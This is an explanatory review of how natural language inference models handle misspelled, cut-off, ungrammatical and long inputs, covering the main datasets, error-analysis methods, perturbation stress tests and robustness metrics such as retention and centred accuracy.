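# Robustness of natural language inference models to malformed and long sentences

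## What does an NLI model do, and what counts as malformed or long?

A natural language inference (NLI) model reads a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since there may or may not be a stick. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave these examples to the people who wrote their dataset.

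The task took shape in the PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005. At first, systems only had to classify whether a text entailed a hypothesis, and the three-way version arrived in 2008 (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025). Researchers use NLI mostly to test language understanding, though some also use it to check chatbots' answers, as in *Revisiting NLI* (2025).

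Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if there is no possible situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. The two dogs could be on an indoor sports field, so strictly speaking the premise doesn't entail that there are animals outdoors. In NLI, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) traces this probabilistic definition to the PASCAL challenges. Bowman and colleagues told their writers to use the text "and what you know about the world". The survey by AL Jallad and colleagues stretches this quite far by treating "I like reading research papers" as following from "I enjoy research work", though a chemist could enjoy lab work and dislike reading papers.

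World knowledge isn't always enough to tell whether two sentences contradict each other. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for captions of a single photo, so that a reader can assume both sentences describe the same scene.

### The datasets

Four datasets appear often in robustness research, and their sentences differ considerably in length and in how well formed they are.

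Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) because the earlier challenge sets, with fewer than a thousand examples each, were too small for training neural networks. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The resulting 570,152 sentence pairs are short, averaging 14.1 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in the premise and 8.3 in the hypothesis. The spelling is mostly correct, though writers often left out capitals and punctuation.

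To go beyond captions, which mostly describe visible scenes, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI. The corpus has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and transcribed telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test items come from five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test items come from the other five. Premises average 22.3 words, and the longest has 401. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, which are mostly fluent and never exceed 70 words, so most of the malformed or long text in MultiNLI is in the premises. For example, one telephone premise ends "it wasn't just you know it was really funny".

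Whether SNLI or MultiNLI is better formed depends on the measure. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) describes SNLI as more grammatical and MultiNLI as having many ungrammatical or loosely structured sentences. Yet an automatic parser found a complete sentence in 91% of MultiNLI premises and only 74% of SNLI's. The parser's results probably reflect something other than grammaticality, since a normal caption like "An older and younger man smiling" lacks a full verb, while a rambling telephone turn can still parse as a sentence.

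Between 98% and 100% of the premises in Adversarial NLI (ANLI) are longer than twenty words, compared with 14% in SNLI and just under 40% in MultiNLI. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, wanted a benchmark that models would not master within a year or two. They showed a writer a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that would fool a strong model. Other people then had to confirm that the label was right. They ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first round used Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters, and the third added news, fiction, transcribed speech and how-to texts. A low ANLI score should not be read as a length effect, because the writers were looking for any weakness in the model, and 58% of the items that Nie and colleagues analysed require outside facts or further reasoning.

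The fourth dataset, XNLI, tests whether a model trained in one language works in another. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 new English pairs by the MultiNLI procedure and hired professionals to translate them into fourteen more languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Premises average between 17 and 28 tokens depending on the language. Translation seems to have preserved the labels, since bilingual annotators recovered the agreed label for 85% of a sample in English and 83% of a sample in French.

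### From a pair of texts to a label

The older kind of NLI model is the sentence-pair classifier, a network that developers train on large amounts of plain text and then fine-tune (train further) on labelled pairs. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most later classifiers follow. Its model would process the example of the dogs and the field as follows.

A tokeniser first splits the premise and hypothesis into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". It can also process misspelled words, but usually splits them into odd pieces. The tokens then go into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. For each token, the model adds up three vectors (lists of numbers) that it learned in training: one for the token itself,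 one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the premise or the hypothesis.

BERT has position vectors for only 512 tokens, so users have to cut or split any longer pair. Most NLI pairs are much shorter, though MultiNLI's 401-word premise might well exceed the limit once the tokeniser has broken up its rarer words. Long inputs are also slow to process, because the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the length. To save time, Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and used 512 only for the rest.

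The token vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT and twenty-four in the larger. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors. Because the two texts are in one sequence, attention can update "animals" directly from "dogs", and "outdoors" from "field". Earlier models often encoded each sentence as a separate vector before comparing the two. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) tested six models of that type.

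For the final decision the classifier uses only the last vector of the marker at the front, called C. It multiplies C by a matrix W that has one row per label, which gives three scores, z = CWᵀ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Suppose the classifier gives the dogs pair scores of 3.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the output is entailment. The three probabilities always add up to one, and there is no fourth label for gibberish, so the classifier has to divide its probability among these three even when the text makes no sense.

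A large language model (LLM) doesn't need the special output layer, because the user can describe the task in words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ended their prompt with "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction." For the models they ran themselves, they took whichever of the three words was most likely to come next as the prediction. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, instead used a multiple-choice question and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Some hosted models don't return these probabilities, so the tester must rely on the written answer alone.

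Prompts can also include a few solved examples. Madaan and colleagues found that models did poorly on most of their datasets with no examples and much better with one, but these models had no instruction training. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) found that short, plain prompts generally worked well for five small instruction-trained models and that a few examples often did as well as many. Length also constrains LLMs much less. In that study, Mistral 7B could take in 32,768 tokens at once and Llama 3.1 8B could take in 128,000.

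On undamaged text, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted LLMs now score about the same on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 88.9% and 89.3% for the LLMs Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B with no examples in the prompt. GPT-4o got 81.5%. The best fine-tuned classifiers still have a small lead. In the figures that Dikaios and colleagues collect, DeBERTa Large scores 91.1%. On ANLI, however, Qwen3.8-27B reached 75.2%, while a larger RoBERTa trained on ANLI itself reached only 56.1%.

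### Sorting the inputs

Pielka, Rode and colleagues (2022), in *A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models*, read through the mistakes of a classifier for German. The inputs they list as difficult for it include broken-off sentences, cut-off words, elliptical phrases and long, complicated paragraphs. They give examples but no counts, and say that a quantitative check should follow. Their list mixes damaged language with language that is only difficult, so the table below separates the two, using the dog example again.

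| Input | Example | Malformed? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled word | Two dosg are running through a field. | Yes |
| Cut-off word | Two dogs are runn through a field. | Yes |
| Grammatical error | Two dogs is running through a field. | Yes |
| Sentence broken off midway (anacoluthon) | Two dogs are running through the, well, there's this field. | Yes |
| Scrambled words | Field two through running a dogs are. | Yes |
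| Missing words | Two are running through a. | Yes |
| Ellipsis | Two dogs are running through a field, and a third is too. | No |
| Nested clause | Two dogs the farmer keeps are running through a field. | No |
| Long sentence | Two dogs are running through a field, past the barn and the pond, while a man in a red coat calls to them from the gate and a girl counts the sheep. | No |
| Long premise | A page about a farm, with the dogs in its ninth sentence. | No |

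Ellipsis leaves out words that the reader can supply, such as what the third dog is doing. Pielka and colleagues discuss the two-word review "Passt genau!" ("Fits perfectly!") alongside incomplete sentences, but they also note that both German and English accept such constructions. Nesting is just as correct. In the table's example, the clause "the farmer keeps" stands between the subject and its verb, which linguists call centre-embedding. The reader has to remember "two dogs" until reaching "are running". Test sets for ordinary grammar cover both ellipsis and nesting. AL Jallad and colleagues list ellipsis among the topics of FraCaS, a collection of inference problems from 1996, and relative clauses among those of the Arabic benchmark ALUE. Cleaning up the input won't help a model that fails on sentences like these, because they contain no errors.

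A text can be long because it has one long sentence or many short ones, and these may well be different problems for a model. In real text, length also tends to occur with other features. MultiNLI's telephone premises are the least likely of the ten genres to be complete sentences (71%) and the second longest, averaging 25.9 words. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues tried still scored 72.2% on them, equal to its average for the whole corpus. Its worst genre was the well-edited magazine *Slate*, at 67.9%. However, the telephone genre also had more training pairs than any other. Because genres differ in several ways at once, comparing them reveals little about the effect of any single feature.

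### Two opposite failures

Suppose a model correctly labels the dogs pair as entailment, and someone then alters the premise. If changing "dogs" to "dosg" turns the answer to neutral, the model is over-sensitive, because its prediction changed although the relation between the texts did not. A model is over-stable if it keeps its prediction after an edit has removed the meaning that supported it. For example, it might still output entailment at 0.91 for the premise "Two are running through a", which no longer shows whether there are animals outdoors. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found evidence of this in models that kept a good part of their MultiNLI accuracy after every noun was removed.

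A model can also fail to change its prediction when the meaning of a well-formed sentence changes. Pielka and colleagues paired "Tim sits next to the bathtub" with "Tim washes himself", then replaced "next to" with "in", "on" and "under". The prediction stayed the same each time.

A good model should keep its answer whenever an alteration is label-preserving, meaning that the original label is still correct. Some alterations preserve the label as a matter of logic. Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" five times to the end of premises. Because this phrase is true in every possible world, the padded premise is logically equivalent to the original, so it still entails, contradicts or leaves open the same hypotheses. Human readers agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of these padded pairs.

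No such argument applies to spelling errors, where the correct answer depends on the hypothesis and on what a reader can recover from the misspelled sentence. If a one-letter change turns "dogs" into "hogs", "There are animals outdoors" still follows but "There are dogs outdoors" does not, so a model is right to change its answer to the second. Similarly, when words are scrambled, a reader can still piece together the sentence about dogs in a field, but can't tell from "chased dog cat the the" which animal did the chasing.

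When the damage removes the information needed to judge the hypothesis, the model should become unsure, spreading its probability over two or three labels. This differs from a confident neutral, which means that the premise is clear but doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Models should also be unsure about some undamaged pairs. Madaan and colleagues cite the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" with the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it". Of 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. If a typo changes a model's answer on a pair like that, the change is hard to call a failure of robustness.

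## How is an error traced to a feature of the input?

The most direct way to find out why a model errs is to read its mistakes and look for what they have in common. Pielka and colleagues did this for German with XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on text in 100 languages. *Detecting Contradictions in German Text* (Pucknat, Pielka and Sifa, 2021) had given them reason to expect errors. It compared four kinds of model on a machine translation of SNLI, and XLM-RoBERTa performed clearly best, but the models did not transfer very well to the German part of XNLI. This suggested that the translated SNLI captions covered too few topics and types of contradiction.

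Pielka and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each of two datasets. One was SNLI, with 100,000 training pairs that DeepL had translated. The other came from German news sites, tweets, employer ratings, and reviews of games and products. For about 10,000 of the pairs in the second dataset, annotators read a text and wrote a hypothesis for it. For about 31,000, a program matched two existing texts on similar topics, and annotators only chose a label. They could throw out a pair if the texts were unrelated or if one of them made no sense. This left 40,589 pairs.

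Both datasets have only two labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", and the second covers both entailment and neutral. This hides some errors. If a typo in "dogs" makes a model answer neutral instead of entailment, the answer still counts as correct.

According to Pielka and colleagues, the model went wrong "whenever" it met a grammatically incomplete or incorrect sentence. Without counts, it's hard to know how literally to take that. When a sentence broke off or a word was cut short, the model had trouble working out what the sentence meant or which word another one referred to. With long, complicated sentences, it often missed the important words. They also list negation, rare terms, metaphors and words with several meanings as sources of error, and say prepositions of place caused the highest error rate.

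### Two misread reviews

Pielka and colleagues illustrate the problem with length using two reviews from a shop. In the premise, a customer likes the idea of organic oils and so has placed an order. The five-sentence hypothesis praises the shop's goodwill: after a parcel got lost and the replacement arrived with a broken bottle, the shop replaced the bottle and added a free one. The annotators found no contradiction, but the model predicted one. Pielka and colleagues think the model made this error because the hypothesis never mentions the oils again and has so many clauses.

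That explanation could be right, but the hypothesis also contains a lost parcel, a broken bottle and the word "leider" ("unfortunately") twice, while the premise is entirely positive. A model that treats a difference in tone as a contradiction might make the same mistake on a much shorter text.

The example for ellipsis has the same problem. The premise is a four-sentence complaint that a bedsheet feels like plastic and isn't good enough for a tenant, and the hypothesis is "Passt genau!" ("Fits perfectly!"). The model again wrongly predicted a contradiction, and Pielka and colleagues doubt that it can work out the meaning of such a short phrase. But the error could also come from the long premise, the near absence of shared words, or the opposite opinions of the product. The German premise is also malformed, since it runs two clauses together without a connecting word, and this could have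 caused the error too.

The correct labels are also debatable. A sheet can fit perfectly and still feel like plastic, so "no contradiction" seems fair. But in another pair from the same dataset, one customer praises a necklace and its fast delivery while another complains of slow delivery and missing tracking, and the pair is labeled "contradiction". That label is correct only if both reviews are about the same order. The oil reviews might also be about different orders, and another annotator could have discarded that pair as unrelated.

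Even the bathtub example, which Pielka and colleagues wrote themselves, is doubtful. They label "Tim sits next to the bathtub" and "Tim washes himself" a contradiction, though someone could wash while sitting next to a bathtub. The model answers "no contradiction" both for this pair and when "in" replaces "next to", and the second answer is correct.

In all three errors that they print from their data, the model predicted a contradiction where the annotators saw none. If it predicts contradiction too readily in general, it will make such errors on all sorts of text, including long and elliptical text. To rule this out, one would need to know how often it makes the same mistake on short, complete sentences.

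The quantitative check that Pielka and colleagues call for would help, because it would count how many of the samples with a given feature the classifier gets wrong. In its next papers, the group worked on remedies instead. *Towards Linguistically Informed Multi-Objective Transformer Pre-Training for Natural Language Inference* (Pielka, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) mentions incomplete sentences as one reason for teaching models some grammar and word meanings before fine-tuning. After the models were trained to predict parts of speech and word senses, BERT's score on English SNLI rose from 88.6% to 90.4%, while the larger XLM-RoBERTa's stayed at 91.5%. These are overall scores, so BERT's gain could have come from any kind of sentence.

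Deußer, Pielka and colleagues, in *Contradiction Detection in Financial Reports*, applied similar training to paragraphs from annual reports. Their best model had an F1 score of 89.55%, which combines the share of contradictions it found with the share of its detections that were correct. They had to leave out a few pairs that exceeded the model's 512-token limit, though these would have been the most useful for studying length. Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, then produced about 1,500 artificial contradictions and sorted them by type, such as negation or mismatched numbers. Some were accidentally malformed ("A old girl sitting at a table"), but the paper doesn't test whether this affects a classifier.

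### Why a share of errors is not an error rate

Naik and colleagues took samples of 100 MultiNLI pairs that the best sentence encoder of the time had misclassified, assigned each error to a likely cause, and counted the errors for each cause.

| Likely cause | Matched genres | Mismatched genres |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29% | 28% |
| None visible | 26% | 20% |
| Negation | 13% | 12% |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | 14% |
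| Ambiguity | 6% | 8% |
| Antonyms | 5% | 4% |
| Numbers | 4% | 4% |
| Length mismatch | 3% | 6% |
| Grammaticality | 3% | 4% |

(The matched column adds up to 101% in the original.) "Word overlap" covers pairs that share many words and wrongly get the label entailment, and pairs that share few and wrongly get neutral. "Grammaticality" means spelling errors or a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, and "length mismatch" means the premise is much longer than the hypothesis.

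A count of 3 out of 100 is weak evidence that malformed and long text hardly matter. If the sample was random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the difference between 3% and 6% for length may be noise.

Assigning errors to categories also takes judgement. The example for length mismatch pairs a 34-word premise about world music with a ten-word hypothesis. But the premise is also rambling speech, beginning "So you know well a lot of the stuff you hear", and its meaning depends on the word "not", so the example could have gone under grammaticality or negation. In the example for grammaticality, the premise begins "So if there are something interesting or something worried" and then invites the reader to phone at any time. The hypothesis is that the person is open to a call anytime. The model answered entailment and the official label is neutral, but entailment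 seems reasonable by common sense, and the bad grammar may have had nothing to do with the disagreement.

Other annotators have found it hard to agree on such categories. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports how consistently people tagged ANLI items, using Cohen's kappa. This measure is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree:

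κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For spelling errors, the annotators agreed on 94% of items, but kappa was only 0.22. Because the tag is rare, two people who applied it at random would agree about 92% of the time, mostly by both leaving an item untagged. Kappa was 0.31 for imperfections as a whole, compared with 0.73 for negation and 0.91 for counting.

Even with a perfect count of causes, one has to know how common malformed text is among all the inputs to tell how much it hurts a model. Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,500 wrong, and 75 of the wrong pairs (3%) contain malformed text. The table shows what this would mean if malformed text were rare, fairly rare or common in the whole set.

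| Malformed pairs among the 10,000 | Error rate on malformed pairs | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 75% | 24.5% |
| 300 (3%) | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 7.5% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, malformed text makes up 3% of the errors and 3% of the inputs, so it has no visible effect. In the top row it triples the error rate, and in the bottom row the model does better on malformed text than on the rest. The general rule is:

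error rate with the feature = overall error rate × (share of errors with the feature / share of inputs with the feature)

Naik and colleagues report only the share of errors due to each cause, because they sampled only wrong answers. Dividing their 3% for misspelling by the share of misspelled pairs in MultiNLI wouldn't show how error-prone those pairs are either. They gave each error a single cause, so a misspelled pair with a lot of word overlap could have been counted under word overlap.

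*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes a better approach, used in a competition on MultiNLI. The organisers tagged 1,000 development pairs with every listed feature they contain, whether or not a model got them right. For example, a pair counts as having a long sentence if the premise has more than 30 words or the hypothesis more than 16. Anyone can use these tags to compare a model's error rates on long and short pairs.

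The comparison still doesn't show that length is the cause, since long pairs may differ from short ones in other ways. Results on antonyms show how misleading such a comparison can be. Naik and colleagues found that simple baseline models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI pairs tagged for antonyms. But two baselines scored only 13% and 6% on new pairs, each made of a sentence and a copy with one word replaced by its antonym. The models could probably use other clues to the label in the ordinary pairs, but the new pairs gave them only the antonym, and they mostly answered entailment because all the other words matched.

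### Changing one feature at a time

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) warn in *Errudite* that sorting a small sample of errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions. They instead recommend testing a suspected cause by rewriting the input and running the model again. In the bedsheet example, one could replace "Passt genau!" with "The sheet fits the mattress perfectly" and leave the premise unchanged. If the model still predicts a contradiction, ellipsis probably isn't the cause. One could then shorten the premise, or make the complaint milder, and see which change corrects the answer.

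Robustness tests trace errors to a feature of the input by using hundreds or thousands of premise-hypothesis pairs, each matched with a copy that differs in one respect, so the topic, genre and difficulty stay roughly the same. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, controlled the differences especially closely. They took pairs from SNLI's training set, so that the models had already seen the words and sentence structures, and swapped two related words between premise and hypothesis. For example, "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" entails "A pair of siblings are on a bridge". After the swap, the girl is on a bridge and the siblings are on a footbridge. The sentences are as long as before and the other words are in the same order, but the correct label is now neutral, since not every bridge is a footbridge.

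Because such swaps can change the label, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues relabelled these pairs by hand and discarded any that made no sense. The accuracy of ESIM, the strongest of their three models, fell from 89.8% on the original pairs to 64.8% after the swap, and was 31.5% on the pairs whose label had changed. If they had kept the original labels, they would have marked many of these wrong answers as correct.

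Naik and colleagues wanted tests that a program could build from thousands of sentences. They turned most of the causes of error in their typology into six stress tests, leaving out ambiguity and real-world knowledge. Two tests check whether a model can reason about antonyms and numbers, three add a distraction, and one adds noise.

| Test | How the program builds it | Labels that people confirmed |
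|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a noun or adjective with its antonym | 86% |
| Numbers | Changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | 91% |
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 91% |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Not reported |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | 85% |
| Spelling | Swaps two neighbouring letters in a hypothesis word, or replaces one with the next key on the keyboard | Not reported |

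The spelling test covers only part of the grammaticality category, since it contains no agreement errors. The length test also covers only one kind of length. Adding five empty phrases to the end of a premise makes it longer but not more complicated, and the reader needs no information from the added words.

An edit can also affect more than the feature it was meant to test. The negation test lowered the accuracy of six models by about 23 points on average. The models wrongly predicted neutral more often, whereas a reaction to the word "not" should have made them wrongly predict contradiction more often. Naik and colleagues suspect that the extra words made the two sentences look less alike. Their word overlap test, which adds a similar phrase without "not", supports this. The accuracy of a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions, fell from 70.2% to 57.0%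 with "and true is true" and to 51.4% with "and false is not true". The phrase without negation therefore lowered its accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 19 for the phrase with negation.

A model can also learn to ignore a particular edit. When Naik and colleagues retrained the BiLSTM on examples with "and false is not true", its accuracy on the negation test rose to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead. A good result on one perturbation is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the feature in general, so it helps to try several versions.

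### Does the label survive the change?

A lower score counts against a model only if the original labels are still correct. The surest check is to have people label the altered pairs without seeing the original labels. Ideally, the same people should also label the unaltered pairs, since they won't agree with every label even there. If they agree with 90% of the labels on the original pairs and 85% on the altered ones, the change has probably confused readers or altered the meaning in some pairs, and a small drop in a model's accuracy is not a concern.

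For large tests, some researchers use an LLM to judge whether an edited text keeps its original meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a program that applies 68 kinds of edit one at a time, so that a tester can tell which edit had which effect. Across 313 edited texts, an LLM judged the meaning unchanged in all of those with formatting edits, but in only 74% of those with word edits, which include typos, synonyms and dropped function words. Tran also measured how much of the text each edit changed, since a judge will naturally approve an edit that changes almost nothing.

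A judge like this is given one text at a time, but an NLI label depends on two. Dropping "the" can barely change a sentence's meaning and still affect the label if the hypothesis is about whether there was one dog or several. It's therefore better to have the judge relabel the whole pair.

The results also depend heavily on how the tester picks the edit. Suppose a sentence has twenty possible typos and only one changes the model's answer. A random typo then changes the answer 5% of the time, while a tester who tries all twenty will always find the one that works. Random edits better show how a model handles ordinary careless typing. A worst-case search shows what could happen if someone were trying to fool it, for example to get a false claim past an automatic fact-checker. Naik and colleagues call their examples adversarial, but their program picks typos at random and adds the same phrases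 to every pair, without searching for the edits most likely to cause errors in a given model.

People need to check the results of worst-case searches more carefully. An edit that changes a sentence's meaning is likely to change the model's answer, so a search will probably select edits such as "dogs" to "hogs" and report them as successes.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, in percentage points:

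drop = s_clean − s_pert

Here s_clean is the accuracy on the original pairs and s_pert is the accuracy after the perturbation. The drop is easy to understand, but it can hide many changed answers, because an edit may turn some correct answers into errors and some errors into correct answers, perhaps by luck. Tran found that swapping easily confused words barely changed the accuracy of several models on multiple-choice science questions, even though about fifty answers changed for each model.

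The attack success rate counts only the correct answers that the edit spoils:

attack success rate = 100 × (pairs correct before and wrong after) / (pairs correct before)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and an edit makes 40 of these answers wrong but corrects 38 others. Accuracy drops by only 0.2 points, but the attack success rate is 5%. In a worst-case search, the rate also depends on how many edits the tester tries, so two models' rates are comparable only if the tester used the same search on both.

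Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard test for matched pairs, to check whether changes in accuracy were larger than chance would explain. The test compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. If these were 40 and 38, the difference would not be significant despite the 40 new errors, so the test doesn't replace the attack success rate.

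Neither measure takes account of guessing. A model that has lost all the useful information in a pair can still get about a third of three-way labels right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore use retention, the percentage of a model's above-chance performance that remains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

The c stands for chance accuracy, which is 33.3% with three labels. For example, their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% after they removed all the nouns from the test pairs. This gives

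R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

So the model kept 72% of its above-chance performance. Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83%, which is too generous, because even a model reduced to guessing would keep 38% by that measure. Retention also makes it easier to compare models with different clean accuracies. If a model with a clean accuracy of 56% lost the same 15 points, its R would be only 34.

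R is 100 if accuracy doesn't change, 0 if it falls to chance, and negative if it falls below chance. Whether a high R is good depends on the edit. A model should keep nearly all its performance after a harmless typo. But if the edit removes every noun, a reader often can't tell what the right label is, so an R of 72 is a reason to check how the model is getting its correct answers.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set c to one divided by the number of labels, which works when the labels are about equally common. In the German version of SNLI, where entailment and neutral share a label, this would give 50%, but a model that always answers "no contradiction" would be right about two thirds of the time.

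### When a model favours one answer

Damaged text can also push a model towards one label, which it may then give to almost every pair even though its scores for the three labels still contain useful information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this with centred accuracy. For each perturbation, they calculate the model's average score for each label across all the test pairs. They subtract these averages from each pair's scores and take the label with the highest remaining score. The correction does not use the correct labels.

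Here is an invented example with three damaged pairs. The scores are in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

| Correct label | Original scores | Original answer | Centred scores | Centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 | Neutral | 1.0, −0.5, −0.5 | Entailment |
| Neutral | 0.0, 3.0, −1.5 | Neutral | 0.0, 0.5, −1.0 | Neutral |
| Contradiction | −1.0, 2.5, 1.0 | Neutral | −1.0, 0.0, 1.5 | Contradiction |

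The model answers neutral for all three pairs, so its ordinary accuracy is one in three, no better than chance. Its average scores are 0.0, 2.5 and −0.5, and subtracting them makes all three answers correct. The model's scores therefore did distinguish the pairs, but its bias toward neutral hid the differences.

Something similar happened with the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On undamaged MultiNLI pairs, it gave its most frequent answer 52% of the time. When the nouns were removed, this rose to 87%. The model kept 22% of its above-chance performance as measured by ordinary accuracy, but 49% as measured by centred accuracy. So of the 78 percentage points it seemed to lose, 27 came from the model favouring one answer.

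The effect was even larger for Muse Glimmer 30B, which gave the same answer to 96% of the pairs without nouns. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 67.2% to 35.3%, an R of about 6. Its R from centred accuracy was 47.

Centring treats any overall preference for a label as a bias, which is reasonable when the three labels are about equally common. But if most of the pairs in a test were neutral, it would penalise a model for correctly predicting neutral more often. Centring also requires the model's scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had none for Mistral Large 3, so they used ordinary accuracy, and by that measure it kept 36% without nouns. This is better than the 22% that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept on the same measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49% was calculated with centring, so it can't be compared directly with the 36%.

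## Do misspelled and cut-off words mislead models?

Misspelled and cut-off words mislead NLI models, but the size of the effect varies a lot. One realistic error per sentence typically lowers accuracy by a few points. When half the words contain errors, accuracy can fall by more than 30 points, even though a person could often still read the text.

### What a typo does to the tokens

Older NLI models look up each word in a dictionary that holds one vector per word. A misspelling like "dosg" isn't in the dictionary, so the model typically gives it the same stand-in vector as every other unknown word and loses all the information in its letters.

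Subword tokenisers keep more of this information. BERT's tokeniser splits a word outside its vocabulary into pieces from the vocabulary, working from left to right and taking the longest match each time. In the standard lower-case English version, "dogs" is a single token, but "dosg" becomes "dos" and "g". BERT probably learned its vector for "dos" from Spanish phrases and texts about old operating systems, so the later layers have to infer from "running" and "field" that the sentence is about dogs.

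The cut-off word "runn" becomes "run" and "n", which is much less harmful because "run" still has nearly the right meaning. An error near the end of a word often leaves a useful first piece, while an error near the start can break up the whole word.

Tran gives a similar explanation for LLMs, that typos split familiar words into rare subword tokens. But a model can also go wrong without extra tokens. In some of Tran's examples, swapping a word for one that people often confuse with it changed the answer but not the number of tokens.

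In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much typos disturb GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, on ordinary text. Replacing 5% of the characters with ones from neighbouring keys raised the average negative log-likelihood per token from 3.9 to 5.9, so GPT-2 gave each token, on average, about a seventh of its former probability. Replacing 5% of whole words with random ones raised it only to 4.7. The typos had a larger effect partly because changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. Some of the rise comes from the typos themselves being hard to predict, so the figures don't translate directly into wrong NLI labels.

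### When a cut-off word is still readable

A reader can recover a cut-off word if only one word fits what is left. For example, "runnin" is almost certainly "running", but "employe" could be "employee" or "employer". If the hypothesis is about which of them sued the other, the label depends on the missing letter.

Word endings also carry grammatical information. Cutting "dogs" to "dog" matters for "There are several dogs" but not for "There are animals outdoors". Cutting off an ending can remove a negation, turning "can't" into "can" or "careless" into "care". The negation in "unhappy" would survive because it is at the start of the word.

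The most misleading cuts produce another real word. "Her" without its last letter is "he", which is in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so the model has no sign that anything is missing. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) describes similar cases in Polish, where a common spelling mistake turns "morze" ("sea") into "może" ("maybe"). As with "dogs" and "hogs", a model may be right to change its answer after such an error.

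### One typo in the hypothesis

The spelling test by Naik and colleagues puts a single typo, such as "teh" or "contractimg", in each hypothesis. These are the results for the matched genres of MultiNLI:

| Model | How it represents words and sentences | Original | One typo | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's stacked BiLSTM | Word vectors | 74.2% | 51.1% | 23.1 |
| InferSent | Word vectors, largest values kept | 70.3% | 58.3% | 12.0 |
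| Chen and colleagues' ensemble | Includes vectors built from characters | 73.7% | 68.3% | 5.4 |
| BiLSTM baseline | Word vectors, averaged | 70.2% | 65.0% | 5.2 |
| RiverCorners | Word vectors, averaged | 71.3% | 66.6% | 4.7 |
| Bag of words | Word vectors, summed | 63.5% | 60.3% | 3.2 |

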